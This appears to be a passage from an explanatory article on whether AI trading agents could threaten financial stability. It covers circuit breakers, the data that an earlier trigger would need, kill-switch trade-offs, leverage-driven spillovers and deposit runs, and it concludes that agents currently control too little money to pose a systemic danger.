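British MPs have accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this in April and pointed to its simulations and scenario analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Hall had told MPs the previous October that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By March, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee expected risks to increase, "potentially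 rapidly", according to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

### Why circuit breakers act late

American exchanges now use two main types of circuit breaker. The market-wide type, in its current form since April 2013, stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

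The other rule covers individual shares. Each may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Both rules respond only to price, so they can't act before it moves. They are dependable because an exchange doesn't have to work out who is selling or why. A pause gives people time to check a report and lets buyers return. But the market-wide rule isn't triggered by a 6.9% fall, and a halt doesn't oblige anybody to buy when trading resumes. The rule also doesn't cover crypto, and the automated blockchain trading pools where the FEET rush took place don't share a market-wide halt.

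Trading halts may even cause selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, though prices might have fallen anyway.

A trigger that acts before prices fall would need estimates of how much selling a fall would set off and how much of it the market could absorb. Estimating the selling requires data on agents' holdings, leverage, liquidation prices and exit orders. Estimating what the market could absorb requires data on standing buy orders, including how many come from agents that might withdraw them. Knowing which agents share a model, prompt template or news feed would also help, because one false report could make them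 all trade in the same direction at once. The data would have to cover every broker and exchange and arrive within seconds.

No authority is known to have all this information. The Consolidated Audit Trail, an American database of orders, can link trades across exchanges, but brokers generally report to it by the following morning and don't state which model generated an order. British regulators will start collecting reports on firms' dependence on important outside suppliers on 18 March 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). Those reports could show that many firms rely on the same AI company, but not what those firms' agents are about to sell.

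A company that runs a fleet is much closer to having the necessary data. DXRG recorded every agent's prompt, holdings and orders, so it could have slowed purchases of FEET once a few hundred agents had bought it. A broker with separate agent accounts could do something similar without knowing anything about the models.

Even with perfect data, agents that all sell because of a false report would look the same as agents that all sell because a company really has failed. Stopping the second group would keep the price too high and let the next buyer overpay. It would make more sense for an early trigger to slow orders, or alert a person to check the news, than to shut the agents off.

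A kill switch for all agents could remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose it normally takes $10 million of selling to move the price by 1%, and each 1% fall triggers another $3 million of sales. A $10 million sale then lowers the price by a total of about 1.4%. If switching off the agents cuts the triggered sales to $1 million for each 1% fall, but also means that only $5 million of selling moves the price by 1%, the total fall is 2.5%. Switching off an agent also leaves its positions open, as do the kill functions that European firms must have, so its owner could still face liquidation.

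### How far the losses could spread

Other holders of an asset lose money on paper when agents drive its price down. If the price recovers within half an hour, as it did for most shares in 2010, an investor who did nothing loses very little. But an investor whose automatic exit order sold at the bottom takes a permanent loss, and so does a trader whose position was liquidated on the way down.

Losses reach other markets mainly through borrowing. An investment fund that has $100 million and promises twice the daily return of a share index holds $200 million of exposure. If the index falls 10%, the fund loses $20 million and has $80 million left. Its exposure is now $180 million, but it should be twice $80 million, or $160 million, so the fund must sell $20 million in a falling market. An investor who has borrowed against several assets may have to sell whichever is easiest to sell, even if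 nothing is wrong with it.

The Bank of England's committee saw both kinds of selling this autumn but did not blame AI agents for either. Funds that use leverage to multiply returns amplified falls in South Korean shares. Hedge funds worsened the sharp fall in AI-related shares after the American midterm elections by reducing their borrowing. Spillovers to other markets were limited in both cases. The committee warned that losses in a more severe shock could lead investors to sell in other markets, including government debt.

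Agents could also affect banks without trading. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee examined whether agents might move customers' deposits faster and leave less time to respond to a shortage of cash. If 100,000 agents have been told to protect savings accounts averaging £10,000 at one bank, and all read the same report that the bank is in trouble, they could ask to withdraw £1 billion within minutes.

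For now, the best argument against a systemic danger is that agents control too little money. By July, customers had opened about 70,000 agent accounts at Robinhood. Each account would have to sell almost $59,000 of the same asset at about the same time to match the $4.1 billion sale of 2010. In DX Terminal Pro, the average deposit was about 1.4 ether. With average deposits, the 1,544 agents that bought FEET would have had around $4.4 million in total at $2,000 per ether. That is enough to overwhelm the market for a small coin but too little to noticeably affect a large company's share price.

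Established firms have far more money, but far fewer of them give agents freedom to act. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses, not just trading. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considers agent use limited in systemically important functions.

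Differences between agents offer less protection than the agents' small share of the market does. They help least when a false report reaches every agent, which is also when protection is most needed. Agents with different strategies sometimes trade against each other, and the language models in the ECB experiment disagreed even with identical prompts. But DXAP's agents crowded into the assets on one list regardless of strategy, and false comments misled all three models in the simulation by Ross and colleagues.

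Existing trading halts would probably contain a sudden crash in American shares, though they would not return money to anyone whose positions were liquidated before the pause. They would do little about a slower fall that stays within the limits, or about crypto. At present, agents making the same trades are therefore most likely to cause serious losses in small coins and other thinly traded assets, mainly for people who hold the same asset or have borrowed against it. For the losses to spread to banks or government debt, agents would need to control much more money, and much of it would have to be borrowed or open to immediate withdrawal. The committee expects agents' role to grow, but nobody has published an estimate of the share of trading at which they would endanger the wider system.
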